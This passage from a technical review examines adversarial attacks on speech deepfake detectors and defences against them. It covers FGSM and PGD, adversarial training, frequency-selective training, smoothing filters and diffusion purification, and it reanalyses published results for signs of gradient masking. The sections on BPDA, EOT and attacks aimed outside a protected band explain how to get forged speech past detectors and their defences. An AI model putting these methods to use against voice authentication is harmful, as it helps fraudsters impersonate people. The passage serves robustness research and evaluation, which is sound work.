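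PGD with steps of 0.02 also starts by moving to (0.02, 0.02). The derivative for b is negative at that point, so the next step raises a and lowers b. After five steps, PGD is at (0.10, −0.06), where the score is 0.16 and the detector accepts the forgery. The right direction for b depended on how far a had already moved, but FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point. With 64,000 input values, many signs can change like this.

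If curvature matters, FGSM should fall further behind PGD as the budget grows. This happens with both of Liu and colleagues' LCNNs. On the large LCNN, the gap between the two attacks widens from 1.6 points at ε = 0.1 to 45 at ε = 5. On the SENet, it widens up to ε = 1 and then levels off. A result from Kawa and colleagues is stronger evidence of curvature. Their FGSM attack did less damage as its budget grew, which could not happen on a linear detector because a larger step in the same direction would do at least as much damage.

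Extra steps can also strengthen an attack by allowing a larger perturbation. Zhang and colleagues used steps of 0.4ε, so two steps could reach at most 80% of the maximum perturbation, while five could reach all of it. When the attack covered the whole spectrum, going from two steps to five cut RawNet3's accuracy on real recordings from 65.0% to 23.8%, and some of that drop may come from the larger perturbation. A second random restart lowered accuracy by less than one additional percentage point.

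Burfitt and colleagues cite measurements on image networks showing that the decision boundary near the data is flat in almost all directions. If spoofing detectors are similar, their boundaries may curve sharply in only a few directions, including the gradient-sign direction. FGSM could then cause serious damage at small budgets and still fall well short of PGD at larger ones.

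## What does adversarial training gain, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training perturbs the training recordings to fool the detector as it learns, and teaches it to label the perturbed versions correctly too. Ordinary training doesn't specify what the detector should output for these slightly altered recordings. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) ranks adversarial training among the most reliable defences against adversarial examples and describes training with PGD as the de facto standard. Adversarial training has greatly reduced the error rates of spoofing detectors under attack, but some of them then make more mistakes on clean speech.

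### The objective and the training loop

The defender's problem contains the attacker's problem:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that hurts the current detector most on recording i. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on these worst cases. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, set out the usual training loop, which solves the inner problem only approximately:

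1. Take a batch of training recordings with their correct labels.
2. Start each perturbation at zero or at a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, move every value by the step size α in the direction of its sign, and clip the perturbation to ±ε. Repeat this N times.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed recordings.
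5. Discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

The loop has to generate new perturbations each time because every weight update changes which ones are harmful. Step 3 also accounts for most of the computing time. It requires N extra gradient computations per batch, so training usually takes about N times as long.

For a linear detector, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The attack raises a forgery's score s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, so the loss becomes log(1 + e^(s + ε‖w‖₁)). The three-value detector described earlier gave a forgery a score of −0.3, but adversarial training with ε = 0.1 would treat that score as 0.05. Training can reduce this loss by lowering the forgery's score or by shrinking the weights. Giving weight to an input value helps only if the value separates the classes by more than the attacker can change it.

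The earlier detector with two cues shows how adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The attacker can always reverse the more accurate cue, so the training makes the detector rely on the other one. Its accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 80%, while its clean accuracy falls from 99% to 80%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM needs only one attack step per batch, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been gaining robustness suddenly becomes much better at resisting FGSM and loses almost all its resistance to PGD. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, observed this at around epoch 13 of a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Accuracy under FGSM jumped on the test images as well as the training images, so the network had overfitted to the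 attack rather than to particular images.

They also mapped the decision boundary before and after the collapse. A new boundary had appeared along the direction of the FGSM perturbation, so a small step that way fooled the network while the full step did not. The earlier detector whose score peaked at 0.07 and had fallen again at 0.1 has the same weakness. FGSM training uses only the full step, where the loss is already low, so it doesn't correct the errors at smaller steps. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that networks rarely recover by themselves.

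*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training perturbations start to lower the loss instead of raising it, which can serve as an early warning.

Wong and colleagues tested two remedies on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The first, a random start, initializes each perturbation at a random point within the budget before the FGSM step. For the second, early stopping, they measured accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training data and ended training when that accuracy dropped sharply. The final test used PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

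| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, starting from zero | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, starting from zero, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM, random start, step of ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM, random start, step of 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Early stopping preserves much of the robustness but leaves a poorly trained network, with clean accuracy 14 points lower. A random start works better, but only with a moderate step. A step of 2ε followed by clipping puts every value at the edge of the budget wherever it started, so training again never includes smaller perturbations. PGD training was the most robust but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM with a random start.

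The random start also works only over a limited range of perturbation sizes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli extended this range from ε = 8/255 to 11/255 by not clipping the perturbation after the step. At 8/255, this change also raised accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 47.6%. *SORA* (2026) describes newer remedies that add more noise, penalise abnormal perturbations, or adapt the step size during training.

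Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the loss of features that several classes share. It also distinguishes this collapse from robust overfitting, in which robustness declines gradually as training continues.

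### Large gains on familiar forgeries

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) were among the first to try adversarial training on speech spoofing detectors, in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*. They used a SENet and a VGG-like network, a plain stack of convolution and pooling layers modelled on an image classifier. Both took log power spectra as input. After ordinary training, the researchers trained the networks further on recordings perturbed with ten steps of PGD (ε = 5, α = 0.5). They also tested smoothing filters as a separate defence.

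| Detector | Test recordings | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | clean | 99.97% | 99.75% |
| SENet | under PGD | 48.32% | 92.40% |
| VGG-like | clean | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| VGG-like | under PGD | 37.06% | 98.60% |

These accuracies are for the ASVspoof 2019 development set. A detector that labelled every recording in that set "spoofed" would be 89.7% accurate, only slightly worse than the adversarially trained SENet under attack. If the test used the full development set, the SENet made about 1,890 errors. If all of those errors were on bona fide recordings, it rejected 74% of the bona fide recordings in the set.

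Even so, adversarial training greatly reduces the share of forgeries that pass under attack. Before training, the SENet made so many errors under attack that, even if it had rejected every real recording, it must have accepted at least 46% of the forgeries. Afterwards, it could have accepted at most 8.5%. The same calculation for the VGG-like network gives at least 59% before and at most 1.6% after.

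A major limit of the experiment is that the development set contains the same six kinds of forgery as the training set. Wu and colleagues chose it for that reason, but good results on it are weak evidence of performance on new forgeries. Even without an attack, the SENet of Liu and colleagues handled new forgeries much worse than familiar ones. Wu and colleagues leave attacks on differently distributed data to future work.

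The test used the same attack as the training. Its published algorithm has no random restarts and keeps a step only if the step reduces the loss for the attacker's chosen label. After one rejected step, every later step starts from the same point with the same gradient, so it is rejected too. A stronger version of PGD might therefore have found errors that this one missed.

### Training against several attacks

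Kawa and colleagues trained their LCNN against a changing mixture of attacks, because some attacks are easier to learn than others. Their method gives each attack, and the option of no attack, a sampling weight. For each batch it draws one option at random according to the weights, trains on the result, and updates that option's weight:

wᵢ ← 0.2 · min(loss, 1) + 0.8 · wᵢ

An attack that still causes a high loss therefore becomes more likely. The method then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and averages them with fixed shares: one third for clean recordings and the rest split equally among the attacks.

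With three attacks, for example, the fixed shares are 33.3% for clean recordings and 22.2% for each attack. If the weights start at these values and PGD causes a loss of 0.9, PGD's weight rises to 0.358. After rescaling and averaging, its chance of selection is 26.9%, and the clean share falls to 31.3%. The averaging keeps every option above half its fixed share, so no single attack can displace the others entirely.

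Kawa and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary LCNN for ten epochs rather than training it from scratch, which had trouble converging. After each epoch they measured accuracy on clean recordings and under every attack. They kept the version that scored best on a formula that penalises low accuracy in any of these conditions, partly to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

Averaged over nine attack settings, the LCNN's white-box EER fell from 78.7% to 12.5%, while its clean EER rose from 2.3% to 8.8%.

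| Attack | EER before, at rising strength | EER after, at rising strength |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.3%, 76.9%, 70.7% | 9.9%, 10.8%, 11.4% |
| Euclidean PGD | 95.0%, 97.2%, 97.9% | 12.5%, 15.1%, 18.7% |
| FAB | 63.1%, 63.2%, 63.2% | 9.8%, 11.2%, 12.5% |

The sampling rule itself may explain little of this. In a comparison of training methods, a version without the fixed clean share did only slightly better than choosing attacks at random, and a version that also lacked the gradual weight update did worse than random choice. Reserving a share of training for clean recordings seems to have mattered more than tracking the hardest attack.

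Adversarial training was much less effective against transfer attacks. Against perturbations made on SpecRNet, the LCNN's mean EER fell from 20.0% to 13.1%. Against perturbations made on RawNet3, its mean EER rose from 5.7% to 9.6%. The EER rose in eight of the nine RawNet3 settings and fell only under the strongest FGSM attack, from 13.5% to 10.9%.

Most of this loss comes from errors on clean speech. RawNet3's perturbations raised the original LCNN's EER by up to 11 points over its clean level, but raised the adversarially trained LCNN's by only about two. However, the trained detector's EER on clean speech is 8.8%, which is higher than the original's under most of these weak attacks.

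The low EERs under white-box FGSM evidently overstate the gain from adversarial training. After training, the LCNN's EER was 9.9% to 11.4% under perturbations made with its own gradients, but 14.7% to 15.6% under perturbations made on SpecRNet at the same budgets. An attacker who knows the weights should be able to do at least as well as one who doesn't, so white-box FGSM appears to have missed damaging perturbations within its budget. Euclidean PGD doesn't show this reversal, and it still raised the EER to 18.7% at its highest setting.

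### Perturbing only selected frequencies

F-SAT, or frequency-selective adversarial training, limits the training perturbations to the frequencies where a detector's cues are most fragile. Zhang and colleagues developed it for RawNet3. The method splits each recording into the magnitude and phase of its frequencies and runs two PGD steps on the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz. It then rebuilds the waveform with the original phase. The training loss is

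L = L(clean recording) + 0.1 · L(perturbed recording)

Every training update includes the clean recording, which has ten times the weight of the perturbed one. Zhang and colleagues also applied random noise, filters and other distortions during training. The table shows the share of real and fake recordings that each version classified correctly. The attacks use two PGD steps. The spectral result is an average over four frequency ranges.

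| Training of RawNet3 | Clean, real / fake | Waveform attack, real / fake | Spectral attack, real / fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% / 75.9% | 97.9% / 3.5% | 80.4% / 8.3% |
| With distortions | 97.6% / 94.7% | 74.7% / 66.1% | 63.0% / 57.3% |
| With distortions and waveform adversarial training | 94.7% / 82.5% | 87.1% / 12.4% | 66.5% / 15.2% |
| With distortions and F-SAT | 97.5% / 96.4% | 90.2% / 88.0% | 93.3% / 91.5% |

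F-SAT made the detector far more robust without lowering its clean accuracy overall. On clean fakes, the distortions raised accuracy from 75.9% to 94.7%, and F-SAT added another 1.7 points. F-SAT contributed much more on the attacked recordings.

Perturbing the waveform in training lowered clean accuracy and, surprisingly, left the detector worse at recognising attacked fakes than training with distortions alone did, even when the attack was also on the waveform. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform perturbations disrupt too many useful features at once. This can't be true of all detectors, since training on perturbed waveforms made Kawa and colleagues' LCNN much more robust. Another possible cause is catastrophic overfitting. Zhang and colleagues describe using large perturbations with only one or two steps for efficiency, which increases that risk, but they don't report how robustness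 changed during training.

Accuracy also depended on which frequencies F-SAT perturbed. When it perturbed the full range from 0 to 8 kHz, accuracy on clean fakes fell to 81.8%. With only 6 to 8 kHz it was 97.4%, but accuracy on attacked fakes was two to three points lower than with 4 to 8 kHz.

F-SAT protects the detector less well outside the trained band, as a stronger test makes clear. These are the accuracies of the F-SAT detector when the attacker uses its own gradients:

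| Frequencies attacked | Two steps, real / fake | Five steps, real / fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 kHz | 87.0% / 86.3% | 63.8% / 69.4% |
| 2–8 kHz | 93.1% / 89.5% | 83.5% / 82.6% |
| 4–8 kHz | 96.7% / 94.6% | 96.2% / 93.4% |
| 6–8 kHz | 96.5% / 95.6% | 95.7% / 95.3% |

Under a five-step attack over the full spectrum, the detector accepts about 31% of the fakes and rejects 36% of the real recordings. That is much better than with distortions alone, but far from the scores of 90% or more in the main results. Those averages include two attacks confined to frequencies that F-SAT had trained on. The test perturbations were also very faint.

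### An attack aimed outside the protected band

An attacker who knows about band-limited training could put the whole perturbation at other frequencies. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, tested this adaptive attack on a detector built on the speech recognition model Whisper. Their training method, Mel-BAP, runs five PGD steps directly on Whisper's input, a log spectrum with 80 bands spaced to match human hearing. It changes only the bands between about 4 and 8 kHz, by at most 0.01 on a normalised scale. Unlike F-SAT, it doesn't rebuild a waveform during training. Training weights the clean and perturbed versions equally.

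Their adaptive PGD attack perturbs only frequencies from 0 to 4 kHz. The baseline is an ordinarily trained detector based on Whisper.

| Test | Budget | Baseline EER | Full system EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| PGD, maximum norm | 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean norm | 2.0 | 15.85% | 5.24% |
| Adaptive PGD, maximum norm | 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The full system has about a third of the baseline's EER under every attack, but it was already the better detector on clean recordings, with less than half the baseline's EER. Part of the improvement may come from a second module, which compresses Whisper's features to several sizes and selects among them for each recording. Without this module, Mel-BAP reduced the clean EER from 1.19% to 0.91%, and the EER under background noise and changes of speed and volume from 3.57% to 2.44%. Cui and colleagues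 don't report adversarial attacks on that version, so it's unclear how much resistance to them Mel-BAP adds by itself.

The ordinary and adaptive PGD tests can't be compared because the adaptive test allowed a budget two and a half times as large. The adaptive attack might have done more damage only because of that larger budget, not because it avoided the protected band. Running both attacks at the same ε, along with one over the whole spectrum, would separate the two effects. An attacker with full access has no reason to leave the upper frequencies unchanged if changing them also helps.

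Both PGD budgets were smaller than the 0.01 used in training. The attacks also changed Whisper's input spectrum instead of the audio, so an attacker would have to convert the altered spectrum into sound, which might remove some of the perturbation. Cui and colleagues' baseline used a Whisper encoder pretrained on 680,000 hours of speech, so these EERs can't be used to predict how a small convolutional detector would respond to the same adversarial training.

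### Is the trade worth it?

The effect of adversarial training on clean error varies widely. Alavi trained a detector with an XLS-R encoder against the worst-case filters described earlier. This cut its EER under the filter attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, and the reduction appeared in all five training runs. But clean EER rose by 1.1 to 3.8 points depending on the test set, and the study's overall mean EER hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report no loss of clean accuracy, and Cui and colleagues report an improvement. Both groups used very large training sets, kept clean recordings in every update, and limited the perturbation to high frequencies, so it isn't clear which choice prevented the loss.

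Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on unperturbed recordings depends on how often attacks occur and how much the attackers know. Kawa and colleagues' results for the LCNN allow a rough calculation. Suppose a share q of the recordings carries a white-box perturbation. If we treat the EERs as simple error rates, the ordinary detector has an average error of 2.3% × (1 − q) + 78.7% × q, and the adversarially trained one has 8.8% × (1 − q) + 12.5% × q. The ordinary detector therefore makes fewer errors overall when q is below about 9%.

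If the attackers can only transfer perturbations from SpecRNet and RawNet3, the mean EER under attack is 12.8% before training and 11.3% after. The break-even share then rises to about 80%. These figures are approximate because each EER belongs to a different threshold, and they weight all errors equally. A bank that loses far more from one accepted forgery than from one rejected customer might tolerate the higher clean error rate even if attacks are rare. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* notes that few studies have tested adversarially trained deepfake detectors against transfer attacks, although most fraudsters would have to use them.

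Adversarial training increases computing time. On one type of graphics processor, Zhang and colleagues needed 2 days for training without adversarial perturbations, 4.5 days for standard adversarial training and 8 days for F-SAT. Cui and colleagues estimate that five PGD steps add about 115% to training time and ten steps about 220%. The clean EER of their larger Whisper model was 0.95% without Mel-BAP, 1.02% with one step, 0.87% with five and 0.86% with ten, so ten steps were barely better than five. They measured these differences in single runs, without error bars. The extra computation occurs only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished detector.

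Unseen forgeries are a more serious concern because new synthesis methods keep appearing. Kawa and colleagues tested only on forgery methods used in training, as did Wu and colleagues. In two newer studies, the adversarially trained detector remained more accurate than its baseline on unseen forgeries, with and without an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested on fakes from seven sources absent from training, and all the fakes in Cui and colleagues' attack tests came from commercial services the detector had not encountered.

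Adversarial training is less effective against types of attack that weren't used in training. Alavi also trained a detector on one-step perturbations added to the waveform at 30 dB below the speech level. Its clean EER on In-the-Wild, the collection of real-world recordings, was 11.5%, compared with 13.1% for a filter-trained detector. But on those recordings it gained no protection against worst-case filters, while training on filters gave partial protection. Alavi ran only one untuned version of the additive training, so a better version might give some protection.

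## When does a good robustness score only mean that the attack was weak?

A robustness test counts only the errors that a particular attack finds. If PGD fails on a recording, either no perturbation within the budget fools the detector or PGD missed one that does. A common cause of misses is gradient masking, in which the gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions, so attacks that follow them fail.

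A detector can get a misleadingly good robustness score just by rounding its input. Suppose the earlier detector with weights (2, −1, 0.5) first rounds each input value to the nearest 0.05. A rounded value stays constant until it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The loss gradient is then (0, 0, 0), and neither FGSM nor PGD changes the input, which makes the detector seem perfectly robust. But the perturbation (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) still raises the score from −0.3 to 0.05, because it shifts each rounded value by exactly 0.1. An attacker can find this perturbation by trying all eight combinations of signs, or by computing it on a copy of the detector without the rounding.

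### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper lists five warning signs, each a result that a well-run white-box attack shouldn't produce:

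- One step does more damage than many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use the detector's gradients does more damage than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs, although it could replace a forgery with real speech.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate, although it permits every perturbation that the smaller one did.

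Such a sign appeared in the published results for one of the broken defences. The defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros, and combined this encoding with adversarial training. Accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations computed on another network. Athalye and colleagues then reduced accuracy to 30% with a better white-box attack. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% at the same budget, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

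*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another sign, a large gap between single-step and multi-step attacks, because it suggests that the gradient at the original input is a poor guide. This evidence is weaker because a curved decision boundary can produce the same gap, as it may have done on the LCNNs of Liu and colleagues.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although masking doesn't always produce them.

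### RawNet3 and the flat 21%

The white-box results of Kawa and colleagues contain several of these signs. RawNet3 has an EER of 1.8% on clean recordings. Its EERs under attack, at rising strength, are:

| Attack on RawNet3 | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.2% | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| Euclidean PGD | 31.0% | 45.7% | 55.0% |
| FAB | 74.3% | 82.7% | 85.5% |

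Doubling the FGSM budget against RawNet3 has no effect. Euclidean PGD does much more damage with slightly less energy, and FAB does more still. Testing only with FGSM would therefore wrongly suggest that the model is fairly robust. The reason FGSM fails is less clear.

FAB also follows gradients, which rules out complete masking. But FAB recomputes the gradient as it moves, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original recording, which could be zero or misleading. When a detector is very confident, its loss can be so close to zero that the gradient is rounded to zero, and FGSM then leaves the recording unchanged. If this happened to about four fifths of the recordings in each class, and FGSM reversed the detector's decisions on the rest, the EER would be near 21% at every budget.

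The transfer results make this extreme version unlikely. The strongest FGSM perturbations computed on RawNet3 raised SpecRNet's EER from 2.6% to 20.6%. If FGSM had altered only a fifth of the recordings, nearly all of those would have had to fool SpecRNet too. Counting the recordings with a zero gradient would show how many FGSM left unchanged. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) recommend this check before any attack in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, since it takes only one gradient computation per input.

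FGSM may also be overshooting, as it did on the earlier one-value detector, whose score peaked at 0.07 and was lower at 0.1. To test this, researchers could measure the score at several points along the FGSM direction, or run PGD with the same maximum-norm limit. If smaller steps work much better, the gradients are useful and FGSM is moving too far in one step.

The budgets could also explain part of the difference, since neither Euclidean PGD nor FAB caps the change to each sample as FGSM does. Kawa and colleagues ran FAB under the maximum norm, so its perturbations can be compared directly with those of FGSM. If most of FAB's successful perturbations change no sample by more than 0.001, FGSM's largest budget, then FGSM missed perturbations that it was allowed to make. If most are larger, 21% could be close to RawNet3's true worst case at that budget.

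Finally, the EER can understate the damage when an attack shifts the scores of real and fake recordings in the same direction. In Zhang and colleagues' waveform attack on their own RawNet3, most fakes passed as real, and accuracy on real recordings rose slightly. If the same happened to Kawa and colleagues' RawNet3, many fakes could pass the original threshold while the EER stayed near 21%. The error rate for each class at that threshold would show whether this happened.

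One sign of gradient masking is that transferred perturbations do more damage than white-box attacks. RawNet3 does not show this sign, as perturbations from the LCNN and SpecRNet never raised its EER above 13%. This is weak reassurance, because both networks differ greatly from RawNet3. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise using a source model as similar as possible to the one under test. The LCNN does show the sign after adversarial training, when perturbations from SpecRNet did more damage than white-box FGSM.

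### Why FGSM gets weaker on the LCNN

Before adversarial training, the LCNN's EER under FGSM fell from 81.3% to 70.7% as ε rose from 0.0005 to 0.001. An attacker allowed to change each sample by up to 0.001 could reuse the perturbations from ε = 0.0005 and get 81.3% again, so the 70.7% is at least 10.6 points below the worst-case EER.

Masking is an unlikely cause here because Euclidean PGD uses the same network's gradients and reaches 95% to 98%. Overshooting is a more likely explanation. As FGSM moves further from the original recording, the gradient computed there becomes less relevant, and the perturbation acts more like ordinary noise. Noise tends to make the two classes indistinguishable, which lowers the EER from 81% towards 50%.

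The same process may also explain why FGSM raised the EERs of Liu and colleagues' detectors only to about 50% at its largest budget. Testing both sets of detectors with random noise of the same size would check this explanation.

FAB is the weakest of the three attacks on the LCNN, with an EER of about 63% at all three settings. The most damaging attack differs between the LCNN and RawNet3, so testing with only one attack could make either model look much safer than it is.

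### Attacks with too few steps

Multi-step attacks can also be weak if they stop too early. Wu and colleagues used ten PGD steps of 0.5, which add up to exactly ε = 5, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. If two of the ten steps reverse direction, the net change to a value is six steps, or 3, which leaves 40% of its allowance unused.

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. The step size must stay the same. Halving it to keep the total at ε would still leave the attack unable to recover from a reversal. For small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255, they say white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, and they report that at least ten random starting points work well. Pintor and colleagues cite two image defences whose published tests used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD, and which later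 proved much less robust than claimed. Liu, Wu, Kawa and their colleagues all used ten steps.

Using few attack steps is less of a problem when the attack succeeds. Ten steps were enough to show that ordinary detectors are vulnerable, and more steps could only make the result worse for them. For Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors, the same short attack is a serious limitation, because nobody knows whether they would withstand another hundred steps.

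The PGD algorithm printed in Wu and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent. The attacker picks a wrong label and tries to reduce the loss for it, but the printed step adds the sign of the loss gradient, which increases the loss. The next line accepts a step only if the loss has fallen.

On the three-value detector, the attacker wants a forgery with a score of −0.3 to pass as bona fide. The loss for the bona fide label is log(1 + e^0.3), or 0.85. A printed step of size 0.1 lowers the score by 0.35, to −0.65, and raises the loss to 1.07. The step fails the acceptance test, so the attack returns the original forgery.

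The researchers must have run an attack other than the printed one, since theirs roughly halved the SENet's accuracy. A misprinted plus sign is the most likely explanation. The mistake doesn't invalidate their results, but nobody can reproduce the attack from the printed version alone.

The acceptance test does prevent the different mistake of returning the last point of the search instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. On the one-value detector whose score peaks at 0.07, a first step of 0.06 raises the score to 0.01, and the forgery passes. A second step goes to 0.12, which PGD clips to 0.10, and the score falls to −0.01. Code that returns the last point would record a failure even though the attack had succeeded one step earlier.

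### Smoothing filters

Some defences leave the detector unchanged and alter the recording before it arrives. Wu and colleagues smoothed the log spectrum with filters borrowed from image processing. A mean filter replaces each value with the average of the values around it, a median filter uses the middle value, and a Gaussian filter takes an average that gives nearby values more weight. None of them requires retraining. The VGG-like network's accuracy under PGD changed as follows:

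| Filter | Ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.06% | 98.60% |
| Median | 92.72% | 98.96% |
| Mean | 93.95% | 99.24% |
| Gaussian | 84.39% | 87.22% |

The SENet improved less. The mean filter raised its accuracy from 48.32% to 82.39%, which is still below the 89.7% obtained by labelling every recording "spoofed". The study reports accuracy on clean recordings only without the filters, so their effect on those recordings is unknown. The Gaussian filter evidently does some harm, since it lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by 11 points.

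A mean filter works by cancelling changes that differ between neighbouring values. Suppose it averages 3 by 3 patches and the attacker has changed each value by +5 or −5. If the nine signs in a patch are unrelated, the average change is typically about 1.7. If all nine are positive, the average change is still 5, so the filter does not reduce the perturbation.

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the filter and so has no reason to choose smooth perturbations. An attacker who does know can compute gradients through it. A mean filter is a convolution with equal weights, so including one only adds a fixed layer to a convolutional network, and FGSM and PGD work on the combined network without modification. Its gradients steer the attack towards changes that survive the averaging, and ordinarily trained convolutional networks are known to fail under these attacks. Smoothing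 may force the attacker to use a larger perturbation budget, but the experiment doesn't measure how much larger.

Carlini and colleagues treat resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, and say it does not show how the defence will perform against later attacks. They require an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

### How to attack through a defence

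Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence when computing the score but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. If the defence returns something close to its input, as rounding and denoising do, the substitute can be the identity, which returns the input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. For the three-value detector with rounding, this substitution restores the gradient signs (+, −, +), and the attack succeeds.

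Other defences change the input at random, so a gradient computed from one random draw may be useless on the next. An attacker can get around this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients over many draws to search for a perturbation that works on most of them. One defence that randomly resized and padded images had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under its strongest test. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce this to zero.

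BPDA and EOT also worked against defences that compressed images, reduced their colour depth or rebuilt them from clean patches. The best of these had kept more than 60% accuracy in their original tests, but even the strongest fell to 0%. PixelDefend used a generative model to replace each image with a similar but more probable one, a process called purification. Its claimed accuracy of 46% fell to 9% under BPDA.

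### Purification guided by the detector's score

Kayhan and Yan purify speech with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The system turns the recording into a spectrogram x and mixes in random noise:

noisy spectrogram = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

Here a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means stronger purification. The model then removes the noise step by step, guided by patterns it has learned from both real and spoofed speech. The noise drowns out the small adversarial perturbation, and the model is unlikely to recreate it. But strong purification also removes the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs. The system therefore reserves it for suspicious recordings, in three stages:

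1. It purifies the recording lightly and measures how far the detector's score drops.
2. It compares the drop with a threshold, set at the average drop for unattacked recordings plus a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. If the drop exceeds the threshold, it purifies the original recording strongly and scores the result. Otherwise it uses the original score.

For example, suppose light purification lowers the scores of unattacked recordings by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the system sets its threshold two standard deviations above that average, at 0.5. If a perturbed forgery's score falls from 1.2 to −0.4, the drop of 1.6 exceeds the threshold, so the system applies strong purification.

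The defence worked well on AASIST against attackers unaware of it. Its check flagged 93.0% of perturbed forgeries and only 5.1% of unattacked recordings. The clean EER was 1.8%, and the EER averaged 3.8% over three attacks. Kayhan and Yan use the sum of these two figures, here 5.6%, as their overall measure, and lower is better.

Their adaptive test combines BPDA and EOT. It averages each gradient estimate over eight runs of the whole defence, including the decision whether to purify strongly, and treats the defence as the identity in the backward pass. The sum rises to 25.0% on AASIST. The original 5.6% averages three attacks, but the adaptive test uses only maximum-norm PGD, so the fair comparison is between 25.0% and the original sum for that attack, 6.1%. The next table gives the same comparison for several defences, all with ε = 0.005.

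| Defence | AASIST, unaware attacker | AASIST, adaptive attacker | RawGAT-ST, unaware attacker | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 64.2% | 22.3% | 24.2% |
| Quantisation | 8.2% | 20.0% | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| Band-pass filter | 11.3% | 25.0% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Purification of every recording | 13.3% | 29.2% | 12.4% | 18.3% |
| Purification of flagged recordings | 6.1% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

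Every defence does worse against the adaptive attacker. On AASIST, the selective purifier drops from first place to joint second, behind quantisation, which rounds the audio samples to coarser levels. It ties with a band-pass filter, a defence used earlier for speech spoofing detectors in the code repository *advdefensecm*. On RawGAT-ST, the selective purifier is still the best of the group.

Quantisation isn't a safe alternative. In the test with unaware attackers, it raised the EER of the third detector, Res-TSSDNet, under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 38.5% to 54.3%. The adaptive test didn't include that detector or that attack.

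The purifier's weak point is the decision whether to purify strongly. Under adaptive attack, it flagged only 33.3% of perturbed forgeries on AASIST and 34.2% on RawGAT-ST. Most forgeries skipped strong purification because the attack kept their score drop just below the threshold. Even so, staying below the threshold seems to restrict the attacker, since AASIST's EER under attack was 25.0% with the defence and 64.2% without it.

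These numbers are imprecise because the adaptive test used 120 forgeries and 120 real recordings, while the main experiment used 600 of each. An attacked EER of 25.0% corresponds to about 30 of the 120 forgeries, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 33%. Quantisation's attacked EER of 16.7% corresponds to about 20 forgeries, and a difference of ten is weak evidence for ranking the two defences.

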